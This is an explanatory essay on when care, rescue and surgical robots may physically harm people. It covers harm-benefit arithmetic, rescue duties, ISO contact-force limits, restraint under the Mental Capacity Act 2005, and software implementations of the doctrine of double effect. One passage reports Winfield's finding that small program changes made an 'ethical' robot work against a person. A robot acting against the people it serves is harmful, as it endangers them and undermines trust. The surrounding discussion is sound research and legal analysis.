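Suppose the van has a 50% chance of hitting her, the injury would score 50, and a pull would work 80% of the time. The pull would bruise her, which scores 1, and has a 30% chance of dislocating her shoulder, which scores another 10. The average injury from the pull is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, while the harm averted is 0.5 × 0.8 × 50 = 20. The robot should pull her away, but a change in any of the estimates can reverse the answer.

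| What changes | Harm averted | Harm from the pull | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 4 | Pull |
| The driver is already braking, so p falls to 5% | 2 | 4 | Leave her |
| The vehicle is small and slow, so H falls to 8 | 3.2 | 4 | Leave her |
| The robot is too far away, so s falls to 10% | 2.5 | 4 | Leave her |
| She is frail and the pull may break her hip, so h rises to 25 | 20 | 25 | Leave her |

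With the original severities, the expected harm averted equals the harm inflicted when p = h ÷ (s × H), which is 10%. A designer who wanted the expected harm averted to be at least three times the harm inflicted, which is closer to the German standard of necessity, would require p to be at least 30%.

Necessity also requires the robot to consider gentler methods. If a shout would make her jump clear 70% of the time, it would avert 0.5 × 0.7 × 50 = 17.5 points of harm and injure nobody. The pull averts 20 points but inflicts 4, for a net benefit of 16, so the shout is slightly better on this measure even though it is less likely to save her. If there is time, the robot can shout first and pull only if she doesn't move.

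### False alarms

The street robot imagined earlier makes about ten mistaken grabs for every rescue, so only about 9% of the people it grabs are in danger. That is just below the 10% threshold, so with these severities the robot would do slightly more harm than good. If its makers cut the share of safe people it grabs from 1% to 0.1%, about half of the people it grabbed would be in danger, and the benefits would far exceed the injuries.

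Those benefits would all go to other people, however, and a pedestrian who was never in danger would only be injured by the pull. She did not consent to it and it was not necessary, so a human who dragged her away would have committed a battery unless the law accepted his mistake as a defence. A robot cannot be a defendant, so her claim would be against whoever made or deployed it.

False alarms are common in CPR too. Williamson, Heng and colleagues (2024), in *Does delivering chest compressions to patients who are not in cardiac arrest*, found that roughly one in five people who received CPR from a layperson were not in cardiac arrest, though the figure ranged from 3% to 40% across studies. Of 1,031 people who received CPR without being in cardiac arrest, nine had injuries and 24 reported symptoms such as chest pain. The researchers who studied them attributed no deaths to the compressions.

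The contrast with the 60% injury rate in real arrests is partly misleading, because most of the mistaken compressions lasted less than five minutes and researchers relied largely on medical records, which would miss a fracture nobody had looked for. The risk still appears low enough to justify a rule in favour of acting. The American Heart Association tells laypeople to assume cardiac arrest if an adult is unresponsive and either not breathing or only gasping. Health professionals may check for a pulse, but for no more than ten seconds.

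If a robot that pulls people out of the road dislocates shoulders much more often than brief, mistaken CPR breaks ribs, it needs to be surer of the danger than this rule requires before it acts.

### The duty to rescue

The second half of Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot from allowing harm through inaction, would make rescue a duty. Bartneck (2021), in *The Laws Of Robotics*, discussed it with the philosopher Sean Welsh, who imagined a robot passing a drowning child on its way to buy milk. Nobody has ordered the robot to help, but people would think badly of it if it carried on to the shop.

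Welsh also saw that such a duty could extend to people far away. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that if we must save a child drowning in front of us, we must also give money to save distant children. A household robot that followed this reasoning might leave its chores, travel to Africa to rescue children and charge the trip to its owner's card. The First Law has no limit on distance or cost that would prevent this.

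England, most of Canada and most American states impose no general duty to rescue a stranger. An Ontario appeal judge remarked in 1970 that a person could legally smoke a cigarette on the beach while a neighbour drowned. These systems do impose a duty on some people, including parents, those who have contracted to provide care, such as lifeguards, those who have taken charge of someone helpless, and those who created the danger.

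German law makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, to fail to help in an accident or emergency when help is needed and can reasonably be expected. The duty does not require people to put themselves in serious danger or neglect other important duties. France has a similar offence with a heavier maximum penalty. Vermont is one of the few American states with a general duty to help, and its maximum fine is $100.

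The German limits would suit a robot better than Asimov's wording. A care robot supporting a man on the stairs should not drop him to help someone who has slipped in the next room. It could call for help at once and go to the other person once the man is safe. The legal duty would still fall on people, so a remote operator who saw an accident through the robot's camera might have to call an ambulance.

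Many places also protect rescuers so that fear of being sued does not deter them. American "Good Samaritan" laws generally shield people who give emergency help in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent. In England, a 2015 statute requires courts in negligence cases to consider whether the person was acting heroically in an emergency. India's 2016 law protects voluntary helpers from liability, lets them remain anonymous and prevents the authorities from forcing them to testify. The *Indian Society of Electrocardiology Position Statement on Improving CPR Awareness* lists fear of causing harm and fear of legal trouble among the reasons bystanders do not start CPR.

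Many of these laws protect only volunteers, so they would probably not cover a company that sells or rents out robots. In a country without a general duty to rescue, the company could face a claim if its robot injured a pedestrian while saving her, but usually not if the robot rolled past. The company would therefore have good reason to choose robots that don't attempt rescues. Complete immunity would correct this, but it would also remove a reason to build gentle robots. Insurance that paid injured people without proof of fault, combined with protection from punishment for reasonable rescues, would preserve more of the incentive to build them.

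### Winfield's robots and the hole

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) modelled the duty to rescue with wheeled robots a few centimetres across. One robot was the rescuer, and another stood in for a person walking towards a hole they could not see. The hole was only a marked area in the software, and a camera system tracked the robots' positions.

Every half second, a simulator predicted what would happen to both robots over the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves by the rescuer. The researchers illustrated how the robot chose with a simplified example that gave each outcome a danger score: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for falling into the hole. If the rescuer stands still, it scores 0 and the person scores 10, but if it moves into the person's path, both score 4.

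Under the rule, the robot chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person, and considers its own safety only if the person is equally safe whatever it does. It therefore accepts a collision to prevent a fall. Unlike the calculation for the pedestrian, the rule has no separate term for the chance that the prediction is wrong.

With one "person" to save, the rescuer succeeded in every run. It didn't have to push the other robot, which was programmed to avoid obstacles and turned away when the rescuer came close. The trial showed that a robot could predict a danger and intervene in time, but did not test whether it could use force on someone safely.

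The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole at once. Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Towards an Ethical Robot*. The rescuer saved one robot in 16 runs, both in three and neither in 14. In many of the failures it had time to save one, but it started towards the first, switched to the second and reached neither. It chose again every half second, so a slight change in the robots' positions could reverse its decision.

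Winfield had deliberately given the robot no rule for choosing between the two, partly because he thought ethicists should write such a rule. But the robot could have avoided most of these failures without a theory of whose life matters more, by sticking to its first choice unless switching offered a clear advantage. A reader of the blog pointed out that Asimov had thought of this in *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing an exact tie chooses at random and does not reconsider.

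Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* includes a philosopher's comment that the robot can consider only one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of its actions. The article explains that Winfield's team began with consequences because a simulator can estimate them, whereas duties and virtues are harder to program. The rule also makes no allowance for refusal, so the robot would intercept a competent adult who had inspected the hole and wanted to climb down into it.

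Winfield's group later repeated the work with humanoid robots. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) used the hole experiment in research on how to verify a robot's ethical choices. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) describes how the group also applied the prediction method to robot safety and to imitation.

Another experiment made Winfield doubt the whole project. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), a robot predicted which button a person was about to press and waved its arms to stop her from choosing the wrong one. The researchers found that small changes to its program could make it compete with her or work against her, because a robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will harm them. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield wrote that the risk of someone corrupting a robot's ethics raised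 serious doubts about putting such systems in driverless cars and other safety-critical machines. He still held this view in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), which added that no robots of this kind were in use in the real world.

His worry applies especially to rescue, because a robot strong enough to drag a person out of the road could also drag her into it. An attacker could misuse that strength even if the ethical software were left out, so designers also need to secure the controls and limit how far and how hard the robot can pull.

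### Rescue robots in use

Most rescue robots find people or bring them equipment. Drones and tracked robots search collapsed buildings, and in Sweden drones carry defibrillators to bystanders, who attach them to the patient. Lifeguards can steer EMILY, a motorised buoy, to a swimmer, who holds on to it. In the Triage Challenge, which the American defence research agency DARPA launched in 2023, teams use drones and ground robots to assess casualties from a distance with cameras and other sensors.

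Fewer machines move an injured person. The American company Vecna built BEAR, a prototype robot meant to lift wounded soldiers in its arms, but it did not become standard equipment. Ukrainian forces have evacuated wounded soldiers on remote-controlled ground vehicles. The vehicles generally cannot pick up a casualty, so he has to climb aboard or wait for someone to come out and load him.

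## Physiotherapy and personal care: contact, pain and resistance

A carer may wash, dress and lift the same person every morning for years, whereas a rescuer may hold a stranger for only a few seconds. The injuries in care are usually small, such as soreness after a stretch, a bruised forearm or a tear in thin skin. A surgical patient consents once, before the anaesthetic, but a physiotherapy patient is awake and keeps revising her decision. She may ask the therapist to bend her knee further, wince, tell him that is enough, and let him try again two minutes later.

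Sefton Council's guide for care providers lists washing, dressing, feeding and hair-brushing among the everyday acts that need the person's permission. The person can withdraw permission halfway through a movement, so a care robot has to recognise a refusal in a word, a flinch or a stiffened arm. It also has to limit how hard it presses.

### Pain limits from the factory

The best-known numerical limits on robot contact come from industry. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Researchers at the University of Mainz had pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person first felt pain. The specification's pressure limits are based on those measurements, and its force limits on published research on injuries.

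| Body part | Maximum force | Maximum pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Kneecap | 220 N | 220 N/cm² |
| Forearm muscle | 160 N | 180 N/cm² |
| Breastbone | 140 N | 120 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Jaw muscle | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |

These limits apply when a robot traps part of the body against something. They double for a brief knock from which the person can recoil, except on the head and face.

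A robot has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit. Suppose a gripper closes on a forearm with 150 newtons, just under the force limit. If a soft pad spreads the load over 20 cm², the pressure is 7.5 N/cm², which is harmless in a short grip. If the gripper's hard edge presses the same load onto 0.5 cm², the pressure is 300 N/cm², far over the pressure limit.

ISO set the pressure limits at the 75th percentile of the recorded pain thresholds, which implies that about three-quarters of the volunteers already felt pain at the limit. That may be tolerable for a factory worker who occasionally bumps into a robot arm. In 2025 ISO moved this material into its revised standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, which is current as of 2026.

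The limits are poorly suited to care. The volunteers were healthy adults, and a frail person who takes blood thinners may bruise well below a healthy adult's pain threshold. Duration also matters, because a sore can develop over some hours if pressure closes the skin's smallest blood vessels. Nurses have long used 32 millimetres of mercury, about 0.4 N/cm², as a rough threshold above which these vessels may close, and the factory limit for the forearm is more than 400 times higher. In other cases the limits are too strict. They would rule out CPR, since the 400 newtons in the earlier example is nearly three times the limit for the breastbone, and they would stop many useful stretches at the point where the patient expects some pain.

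### Standards for care and rehabilitation

ISO 13482 is a separate standard for personal-care robots. The 2014 edition covers mobile servants, machines that carry people, and physical assistants such as exoskeletons worn by people who are not patients. A revision extends it to service robots in general. Because these robots are meant to touch people, the standard relies on a risk assessment of each intended use instead of one table of permitted forces. The manufacturer has to remove hazards by design where it can, then add protective measures, and only then use warnings.

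IEC 80601-2-78, published in 2019 and amended in 2024, covers rehabilitation robots with a medical purpose. It belongs to a family of standards for medical electrical equipment whose risk-management process lets a manufacturer accept a remaining risk if the medical benefit outweighs it. The same motorised leg braces can fall under this standard if the maker sells them to treat patients after a stroke, or under a different one if the maker sells them to help older people climb stairs.

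A machine for stretching stiff ankles shows how a designer can limit an injury without forbidding it. Li-Qun Zhang and colleagues described one in 2002 that slows down as the joint resists:

speed = c ÷ resisting torque

Here c is a constant that the therapist can adjust. If the machine turns the foot at 10 degrees per second against a resistance of 2 newton-metres, it slows to 5 degrees per second when the resistance doubles. At a preset maximum torque it stops, holds the stretch and then turns back. These settings protect the joint, but they don't detect whether the patient still wants the treatment. She may want to stop well before the maximum, so she needs a switch in her hand or some other reliable way to end the stretch.

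### Injuries from walking robots

The best records of injury in robotic physiotherapy concern gait trainers, which move a patient's legs through the motions of walking. In *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events During the Use of Stationary Gait Robots*, Bessler and colleagues (2020) reviewed 50 studies of stationary gait trainers with 985 participants. Eighteen of the studies reported adverse events, including at least 169 related to the device, which affected between 79 and 124 people. The range is wide because many reports left out how many patients each problem affected.

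Adverse events affected 8–13% of participants, though the true rate could be higher or lower because the review covered only studies that mentioned adverse events, including those that reported none. Damage to skin and soft tissue was the most common problem, followed by pain and injury in muscles and joints. Some patients also had changes in blood pressure.

Bessler and colleagues traced the most common injuries to pressure and rubbing under cuffs and harnesses, and to robot joints that did not line up with human ones. The effect of poor alignment is easy to underestimate. If the robot's hinge sits a distance d from the knee's own axis, bending both through an angle θ shifts the cuff relative to the leg by

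shift = 2 × d × sin(θ ÷ 2)

If the hinge is 2 cm out of place, bending the knee by 60 degrees produces a 2 cm shift. At every step, either the cuff drags across the skin or the knee takes the strain.

Miller and colleagues (2016) pooled 14 studies in which 111 people with spinal cord injuries walked over the ground wearing exoskeletons. Of these people, 4.4% fell, without injury, and 3.4% had fractures. The review recorded no serious adverse events, which seems inconsistent with the fractures. Bones weaken after paralysis, so a movement that would be safe for most people can break them.

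Many of these patients also have little or no feeling in their legs. A patient who cannot feel a cuff cutting into her shin will not flinch or ask anyone to stop, so her silence is no evidence that the contact is harmless. Her therapist has to check her skin before and after each session and find out beforehand whether her bones can bear the load.

### How people respond to a robot's touch

In 2011 Chen, King and colleagues at Georgia Tech published *Touched by a Robot*, an early experiment on robot-initiated touch. A robot nurse called Cody used the same movement to wipe the forearms of 56 people. It told some that it was cleaning their skin and others that it was comforting them. It warned only some people in each group before touching them.

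People generally reacted well to the robot's touch. Those who heard that it was cleaning their arm responded significantly more favourably than those who heard that it was comforting them, although the physical contact was identical. Participants also tended to prefer being touched without a warning, but this result was inconclusive.

The finding about purpose fits the law, which makes consent depend on understanding what an act is for. The finding about warnings does not justify touching people unannounced, because the experiment measured how volunteers felt about a harmless wipe, and a person may like a touch she was never asked to agree to. A sudden announcement may also have startled people, in which case a robot should explain earlier and wait for an answer.

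Block and colleagues (2021) tested whether a robot could recognise when a person no longer permitted it to hold them. Their HuggieBot 2.0 has a pressure sensor in its inflated chest and measures the forces on its arms, so it can open them when the person lets go or leans back. Thirty-two people each exchanged eight hugs with the robot, and they preferred the hugs in which it responded to touch. Releasing someone is easier in a hug than in care, where letting go can leave a task unfinished.

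### Robots that wash, feed, dress and lift

Newer research robots carry out some real care tasks. In 2024, researchers at Cornell University described RABBIT, a robot that washes, rinses and dries a limb with a soft tool. It uses colour and thermal cameras to tell dry, soapy and wet skin apart. The team tested it on 12 people, one of whom had severe mobility limitations.

Wang and colleagues (2023) ran 510 trials in which a robot pulled a sleeve onto the arms of 17 people, covering 86% of the arm on average. A later system from the same research group predicts the force that each movement would exert on the arm and rejects movements likely to exceed a limit. This deals with a snagged sleeve, but a person who has changed her mind about being dressed may not pull hard enough for the system to reject the movement.

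The most relevant work on interpreting physical contact comes from robot-assisted feeding. In *Feel the Bite*, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) built a robot that places food inside the mouth of a person who cannot lean forward. It has to distinguish an accidental bump, a muscle spasm, a tongue guiding the fork and a deliberate bite. Each calls for a different response, since the robot could injure a person in spasm if it ignored all contact and would never get the food into the mouth if it always gave way. The robot learned to classify these contacts from forces and camera images, and it fed 13 people with various disabilities.

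Lifting robots have made less progress. The Japanese institute RIKEN built Robear, which could lift a person from a bed, but it remained a research prototype. In 2025 Reuters reported a demonstration in which Waseda University's humanoid AIREC rolled a man onto his side, as a carer does to change a nappy or prevent bedsores. James Wright, an anthropologist who did fieldwork in a Japanese care home, found that staff stopped using Hug, a commercial lifting device, after a few days because wheeling it between rooms took too long.

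The participants in the washing, dressing and feeding studies had agreed to take part, so the results provide little evidence about what a robot should do with someone who does not understand why it is touching them and wants it to go away.

### The man who resists washing

In England and Wales, a carer who washes such a man relies on section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Before starting, the carer must take reasonable steps to find out whether he lacks capacity to decide about this wash. During the wash, the carer must reasonably believe that he lacks that capacity and that washing him is in his best interests. If these conditions hold, the law treats the carer as if the man had capacity to consent and had consented. That rules out a claim for battery, but the carer is still liable for negligence, for instance if the water scalds the man.

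The reasonable steps include helping him decide for himself. One of the Act's principles, listed in Cheshire East Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, is that nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed. A familiar carer might show him the flannel and the warm water, or return after breakfast when he is less tired.

Holding his arm falls under section 6 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, under which a carer restrains a person by using or threatening force to do something that he resists, or by restricting his movement, whether or not he resists. A robot that parks across the bathroom doorway to keep him inside is therefore a means of restraint even if he sits quietly. The carer must reasonably believe that the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the man himself, and it must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that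 harm. Neither a smell that bothers other residents nor a delay that disrupts the rota is a harm to him.

How these conditions apply depends on what would happen if nobody washed him.

| His condition | Likely harm if nobody washes him now | What the carer could probably justify |
|---|---|---|
| Sweaty, with healthy skin | Very little | Stopping and trying again later |
| Wet with urine, with reddening skin | Sore skin within hours | More persuasion and a different carer, then a light, brief hold to clean the affected area |
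| Faeces in an open sore | A serious infection | A brief hold by trained staff to clean the wound |
| The same sore, but he fights so hard that the hold may break his arm | A serious infection | Letting go and calling a clinician |

The official notes to the Mental Capacity Act 2005 add that carers must use the minimum restraint and reduce it as the risk falls. Once the sore is clean, they must let go of his arm even if they have not yet washed his back.

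Gentler ways of washing residents often reduce aggression. In a randomised trial by Sloane and colleagues (2004), nursing-home staff learned either to adapt showers to the preferences of each resident with dementia or to wash residents in bed under warm, damp towels. Aggressive incidents fell by 53% with the adapted showers and 60% with the towels. A care home that has tried neither method would struggle to show that holding a resident's arm was necessary.

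Kent County Council's *Guidance on restraint* includes a checklist with questions about who the decision-maker is and whether that person is the right one to act at that time. Both are harder to answer when a robot does the washing, because section 5 protects a person with a reasonable belief, and a robot is not a legal person and cannot hold a belief in the sense the Act requires. The decision-maker is most obviously the carer who started the wash, but she must still have a reasonable belief while the washing continues. If she approved it at eight o'clock and went to another room, she may have no reasonable belief about a man who began to resist at ten past. Her claim to protection would be stronger if the robot stopped and called her back.

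Someone else may have authority to decide. If the man gave his daughter a power of attorney that covers his care and she has validly refused to let a robot wash him, section 5 does not protect staff who use one anyway. Staff may still give life-sustaining treatment or prevent a serious deterioration in his condition while a court settles a dispute.

The greater danger may be repeated restraint. 39 Essex Chambers' *Law and Guidance in relation to restraint* describes care providers that keep implementing plans without making any progress in reducing restraint. A robot could make this worse, because it would hold the man's arm the same way every morning without the unease a human carer might come to feel.

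### When restraint becomes a deprivation of liberty

Sections 5 and 6 can justify restraint but not a *deprivation of liberty*, for which a care home needs separate authorisation. The term comes from Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and its meaning in British law changed in June 2026. Since the *Cheshire West* case in 2014, courts had asked whether a person was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. They had also assumed that a person without legal capacity could not consent to such arrangements.

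The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) explains why seven justices unanimously overruled that decision. Courts must now consider the type, duration, effects and purpose of the restrictions, how staff apply them, how normal the setting is and whether the person objects. No single factor decides the case. A person without legal capacity can give "valid consent" to confinement if he understands his situation well enough to know and communicate whether he is happy with it. If there is serious doubt, a court should not infer consent.

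Valid consent in this sense does not replace consent to being touched. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* quotes the justices distinguishing such consent from legal capacity and from consent to waive a right. A man who is content to live in a care home has not thereby agreed to let a robot wash him, so staff who hold his arm still have to satisfy sections 5 and 6.

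A person's resistance to care now counts for more when a court decides whether they are deprived of their liberty. The government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (June 2026), gives pushing staff away during care as an example of objection. It also states that compliance does not automatically mean consent, and that staff who are unsure whether someone is objecting should refer the case to the local authority or the court.

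A few minutes of holding will rarely amount to a deprivation of liberty. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026) describes a November 2026 case about a Caesarean section for a disabled 17-year-old. The judge said that even forcible restraint that is more than transient does not by itself establish a deprivation of liberty. A locked door, constant supervision and daily struggles in the bathroom would together make a stronger case. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the 'necessary element' of coercion* (2026) discusses *TW v Worcestershire County Council*, in which the judge arranged the recent decisions on a spectrum. A young person happy in a foster home is at one end, a teenager who strongly objects to a secure unit is at the other, and people who object occasionally and changeably are in between. A man who seems settled except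 when someone washes him probably belongs in the middle.

The new test spares contented people a legal procedure built around detention, but it could leave quiet or frightened people without an independent check. The International Bar Association's *Rule of law* reports that disability charities were alarmed. The law may change again. In a September case discussed in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026), a judge found that a 25-year-old autistic man was not deprived of his liberty in his closely supervised home, and the case is now going directly to the Court of Appeal.

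### What a robot could judge from its sensors

| Judgement | What the robot can detect | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Is the contact within the set limits? | Force, pressure, duration and skin temperature | The robot |
| Is he pulling away, stiffening or telling it to stop? | Movement, force and sound | The robot, which should pause if in doubt |
| Is he objecting, in pain, frightened or having a spasm? | Patterns it has learned from him | A carer, unless the pattern is very clear |
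| Does he lack capacity to decide about this wash? | His words and reactions, which it can record | A carer who has tried to help him decide |
| Would he come to harm unwashed? | Wetness, soiling and perhaps redness | A carer or nurse |
| Is the wash in his best interests, and a hold proportionate? | Little beyond the facts above | A carer who knows his wishes and history |
| Is he deprived of his liberty? | How often it touched or blocked him, and how he reacted | The local authority or a court |

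A robot that pauses at every possible sign of refusal will sometimes stop when the person has not refused. If it checks once a second, it makes 1,200 checks in a 20-minute wash. If 1% of them are false alarms, it will stop 12 times for a man who is content, and he will get cold. It could instead respond in stages, first easing the pressure and asking whether he is all right, then withdrawing if he resists again or says no. If it is holding his arm, it should let go, but if it has lifted him off the bed, it must first put him down.

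For some people, an immediate reaction is the best evidence of what they want. The judge in the Caesarean case said that the young woman could express preferences, but usually did so "by an immediate response to what is happening". A robot that treated her movements as noise would ignore the way she communicates.

People with far more information than a robot has can still be unsure what a reaction means. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *What does normality look like for the person?* (2026) describes a hearing about a non-verbal man of 26 who banged his head and injured himself. The judge accepted that this was sometimes a form of communication, but found it hard to be clear what he was expressing. She was also troubled that he had been taking risperidone, an antipsychotic, while the self-injury declined. A manager might see from a care robot's log that a resident pushed the robot away on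 five mornings out of seven, which busy staff could have missed. If a doctor then prescribes a sedative and the pushing stops, the manager cannot tell from the log alone whether the resident has come to accept the wash or is too drowsy to resist it.

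## Intended harm and proportion: the doctrine of double effect

A carer who holds a resident's arm to clean a wound intends the hold but not any bruise it causes. Under the *doctrine of double effect*, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even if it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own life and use no more force than they need. The doctrine appeals to a robot's designer because one test might cover surgery, rescue and care, without a list of exceptions for each.

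### The four conditions

The theologian Joseph Mangan gave a standard version in 1949. An act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

1. The act is good, or at least not wrong in itself.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the harm.
3. The harm is not the means of producing the good.
4. The good is important enough to justify the harm.

Some philosophers add that the person must try to keep the harm small and look for less harmful alternatives.

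| Case | Does the good depend on the harm? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The planned incision | Yes, the surgeon reaches the organ through the cut | Forbidden |
| The pedestrian | No, the rescue would work without the dislocated shoulder | Permitted if the danger is serious enough |
| The man who resists washing | Yes, the painful hold keeps his arm still | Forbidden |
| Amputation to free a passenger from a wreck | Yes, losing the leg frees him | Forbidden |

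The doctrine works well for rescue. It also permits CPR, because chest compressions move blood whether or not a rib breaks. But taken literally, it forbids almost all surgery.

### The surgeon's intended cut

A surgeon can hardly call the incision a side effect, because she plans it and could not operate without it. She might say that she intends only an opening in the skin and merely foresees the wound, but the same reasoning would let a killer say that he intended only to remove a man's heart and merely foresaw his death. Philosophers call this difficulty the *problem of closeness*.

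According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is a misreading of the doctrine to treat every intended harm as wrong. It gives the example of surgeons who amputate limbs to save lives. On this view, the doctrine restricts only grave harms such as death, so it does not forbid a surgeon's incision. A robot's designer still needs to know why a surgeon may amputate a leg when a kidnapper may not.

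One answer is the *principle of totality*, which allows a surgeon to sacrifice a part of the body for the good of the whole. Aquinas justified cutting off a diseased limb this way, and Pope Pius XII restated the principle in 1952. On this view, an incision that serves the body as a whole is not a harm in the relevant sense. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion without relying on theology in *Designing robots that do no harm*, arguing that a surgical robot must recognise that the incision itself is not a harm, although a flawed incision or an accidentally nicked artery is.

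Like Lin's net-harm test, the principle of totality ignores refusals and rules out living kidney donation. Catholic theologians therefore had to defend such donation on other grounds, such as charity.

Another answer is that the means condition protects people only from being used for somebody else's benefit. The philosopher Warren Quinn reformulated the doctrine around the wrong of deliberately involving people in something that harms them in order to further one's own purpose. A surgeon who operates for a patient's sake is not using her in the ordinary sense, but that remains true even if she has refused the operation.

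Exempting only harms the patient has consented to would respect her refusal but would not cover the unconscious passenger in the wreck. Consent is also an addition to the doctrine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it does not fit naturally into the proportion condition, which concerns how the doctor weighs harms and benefits.

Quinn's version also suggests a compromise, since it allows harm as a means but requires a larger benefit to justify it than harm as a side effect would need. A designer could set a numerical threshold, such as a benefit more than ten times the harm. An appendix operation would easily meet that threshold, but so would killing one patient to save eleven.

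### Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program

Computer scientists began to automate the doctrine in the 2010s, though few worked on it. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computing and listed only three that applied double effect. One of the three, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), describes a program that reasons in a logic with symbols for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do.

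| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| F1 | The action is not forbidden |
| F2 | Its net benefit, up to a chosen time, exceeds a threshold γ |
| F3a | The agent intends at least one good effect |
| F3b | The agent intends no bad effect |
| F4 | No bad effect is a means to a good effect |

They also described a fifth clause, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, but left it out of the program because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances.

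The program tests whether a harm is a means by deleting every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm, then checking whether the good effect still follows. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried this on two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one version, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can push the third person in front of it, which will stop the trolley and kill him.

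They scored each death as −1 and set γ at 0.5. The program allowed the switch and forbade the push because only the push needs the third person to be there. If he is deleted from the switch scenario, the trolley still leaves the main track and the two people survive, but if he is deleted from the push scenario, nothing stops the trolley. Every other clause gave the same result in both scenarios, including the one about intention. The program derived its intention from an obligation to save the two people, so it did not count the third person's death as intended even in the push scenario.

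The deletion test suits trolley problems because the harm and the benefit fall on different people, whereas in surgery both fall on the patient. If the program records the benefit as "the patient is well", deleting every statement about the patient also deletes her recovery, so even her soreness afterwards would count as a means to it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition becomes less intuitive when the same object appears in both the good and the bad effect. They also sketch a version for robots that plan in steps, in which an effect is a means if a step towards the good result requires it. That version would correctly classify the incision as a means, since the robot cannot remove an appendix until the skin is open, and the soreness as a side effect, since no step requires it.

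The program also needs access to the agent's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid a person, one of which has learned to like killing dogs. The cars behave identically, but only the one without that preference complies with the doctrine. An inspector therefore needs a record of what each system intends and what it treats as forbidden. The inspector can get the intention from a planner with an explicit goal, but not from a system that exposes only its inputs and outputs. The rabbit-surgery robot learned its movements from demonstrations, so it would be hard to check.

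### HERA's causal graphs

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a simpler method. A programmer draws a graph of an action and its consequences, gives each consequence a score and lists the intended ones. Software then checks whether the action meets the conditions of double effect. One event counts as a cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. HERA can therefore remove a single event from the graph without removing the patient.

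The researchers applied the software to three dilemmas. It permitted diverting a trolley from five people to one. It forbade a care robot from falsely telling an elderly man that the robot would go to the junkyard unless he exercised, because his false belief (valued at −1) was a means of getting him to exercise and so become healthy (+5).

In the remaining case, a boat is sinking under too much weight, and the crew can save three people by throwing the heaviest person overboard. Surprisingly, HERA permitted this under double effect, because he would have drowned anyway and so it did not count throwing him overboard as a cause of his death. A hospital program built this way would not count a dying patient's death as a consequence of removing his organs if its graph recorded only that he dies either way.

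Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a failure in a later system based on HERA. They had modelled a smart home that should evacuate people from a fire at night. People needed the lights to find their way out, but turning them on used electricity, which the model scored as −1. This small negative effect was a means to saving them (+10), so the software forbade the evacuation. Dennis and Fisher had not expected this, and they use it to argue that people can approve an ethical rule without seeing what it implies.

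### An appendix operation and an organ harvest

An appendix operation fails in the same way. Suppose the robot's cut (−1) lets it remove the appendix (0), which saves the patient's life (+5), and the programmer lists only the last of these as intended.

| HERA's condition | Result for the operation |
|---|---|
| The act itself is not bad | Met, because operating scores 0 |
| Nothing bad is intended | Met, unless the programmer also lists the cut as intended |
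| Something good is intended | Met |
| No harm is a means to a good | Not met, because she would die without the cut |
| The total is positive | Met, because −1 + 5 = 4 |

The graph of the cut has the same shape and scores as the graph of the lie to the elderly man, so HERA cannot distinguish the two cases, although the patient can agree to the cut and the man cannot knowingly agree to be deceived.

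Dennis and Fisher were moving towards a fix for the smart home that would also permit surgery. They would treat electricity use as a result of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a step towards safety. For surgery, a programmer would score the opening in the skin as 0 and add the wound, scored as −1, as a separate result of the opening. The wound would then count as a side effect, and the robot would be permitted to operate.

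Suppose the robot takes a healthy patient's organs to save five others. It cuts him open (−1) and removes the organs, after which he dies (−5) and the five live (+25). HERA's original rule forbids this, but only because the cut is a means to saving the five. His death is not a means, since the organs would save them even if he somehow survived without them. If the programmer moves the wound off the causal path to the goal, as in the appendix operation, no harm is a means. The total is then positive (−1 − 5 + 25 = 19), so the rule permits the robot to operate even though the patient dies.

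Scoring every surgical cut as 0 would have the same effect. Hutler and colleagues guard against this by ignoring the harm of an incision only when it is part of a permissible task, but someone must first have decided that harvesting organs is not permissible.

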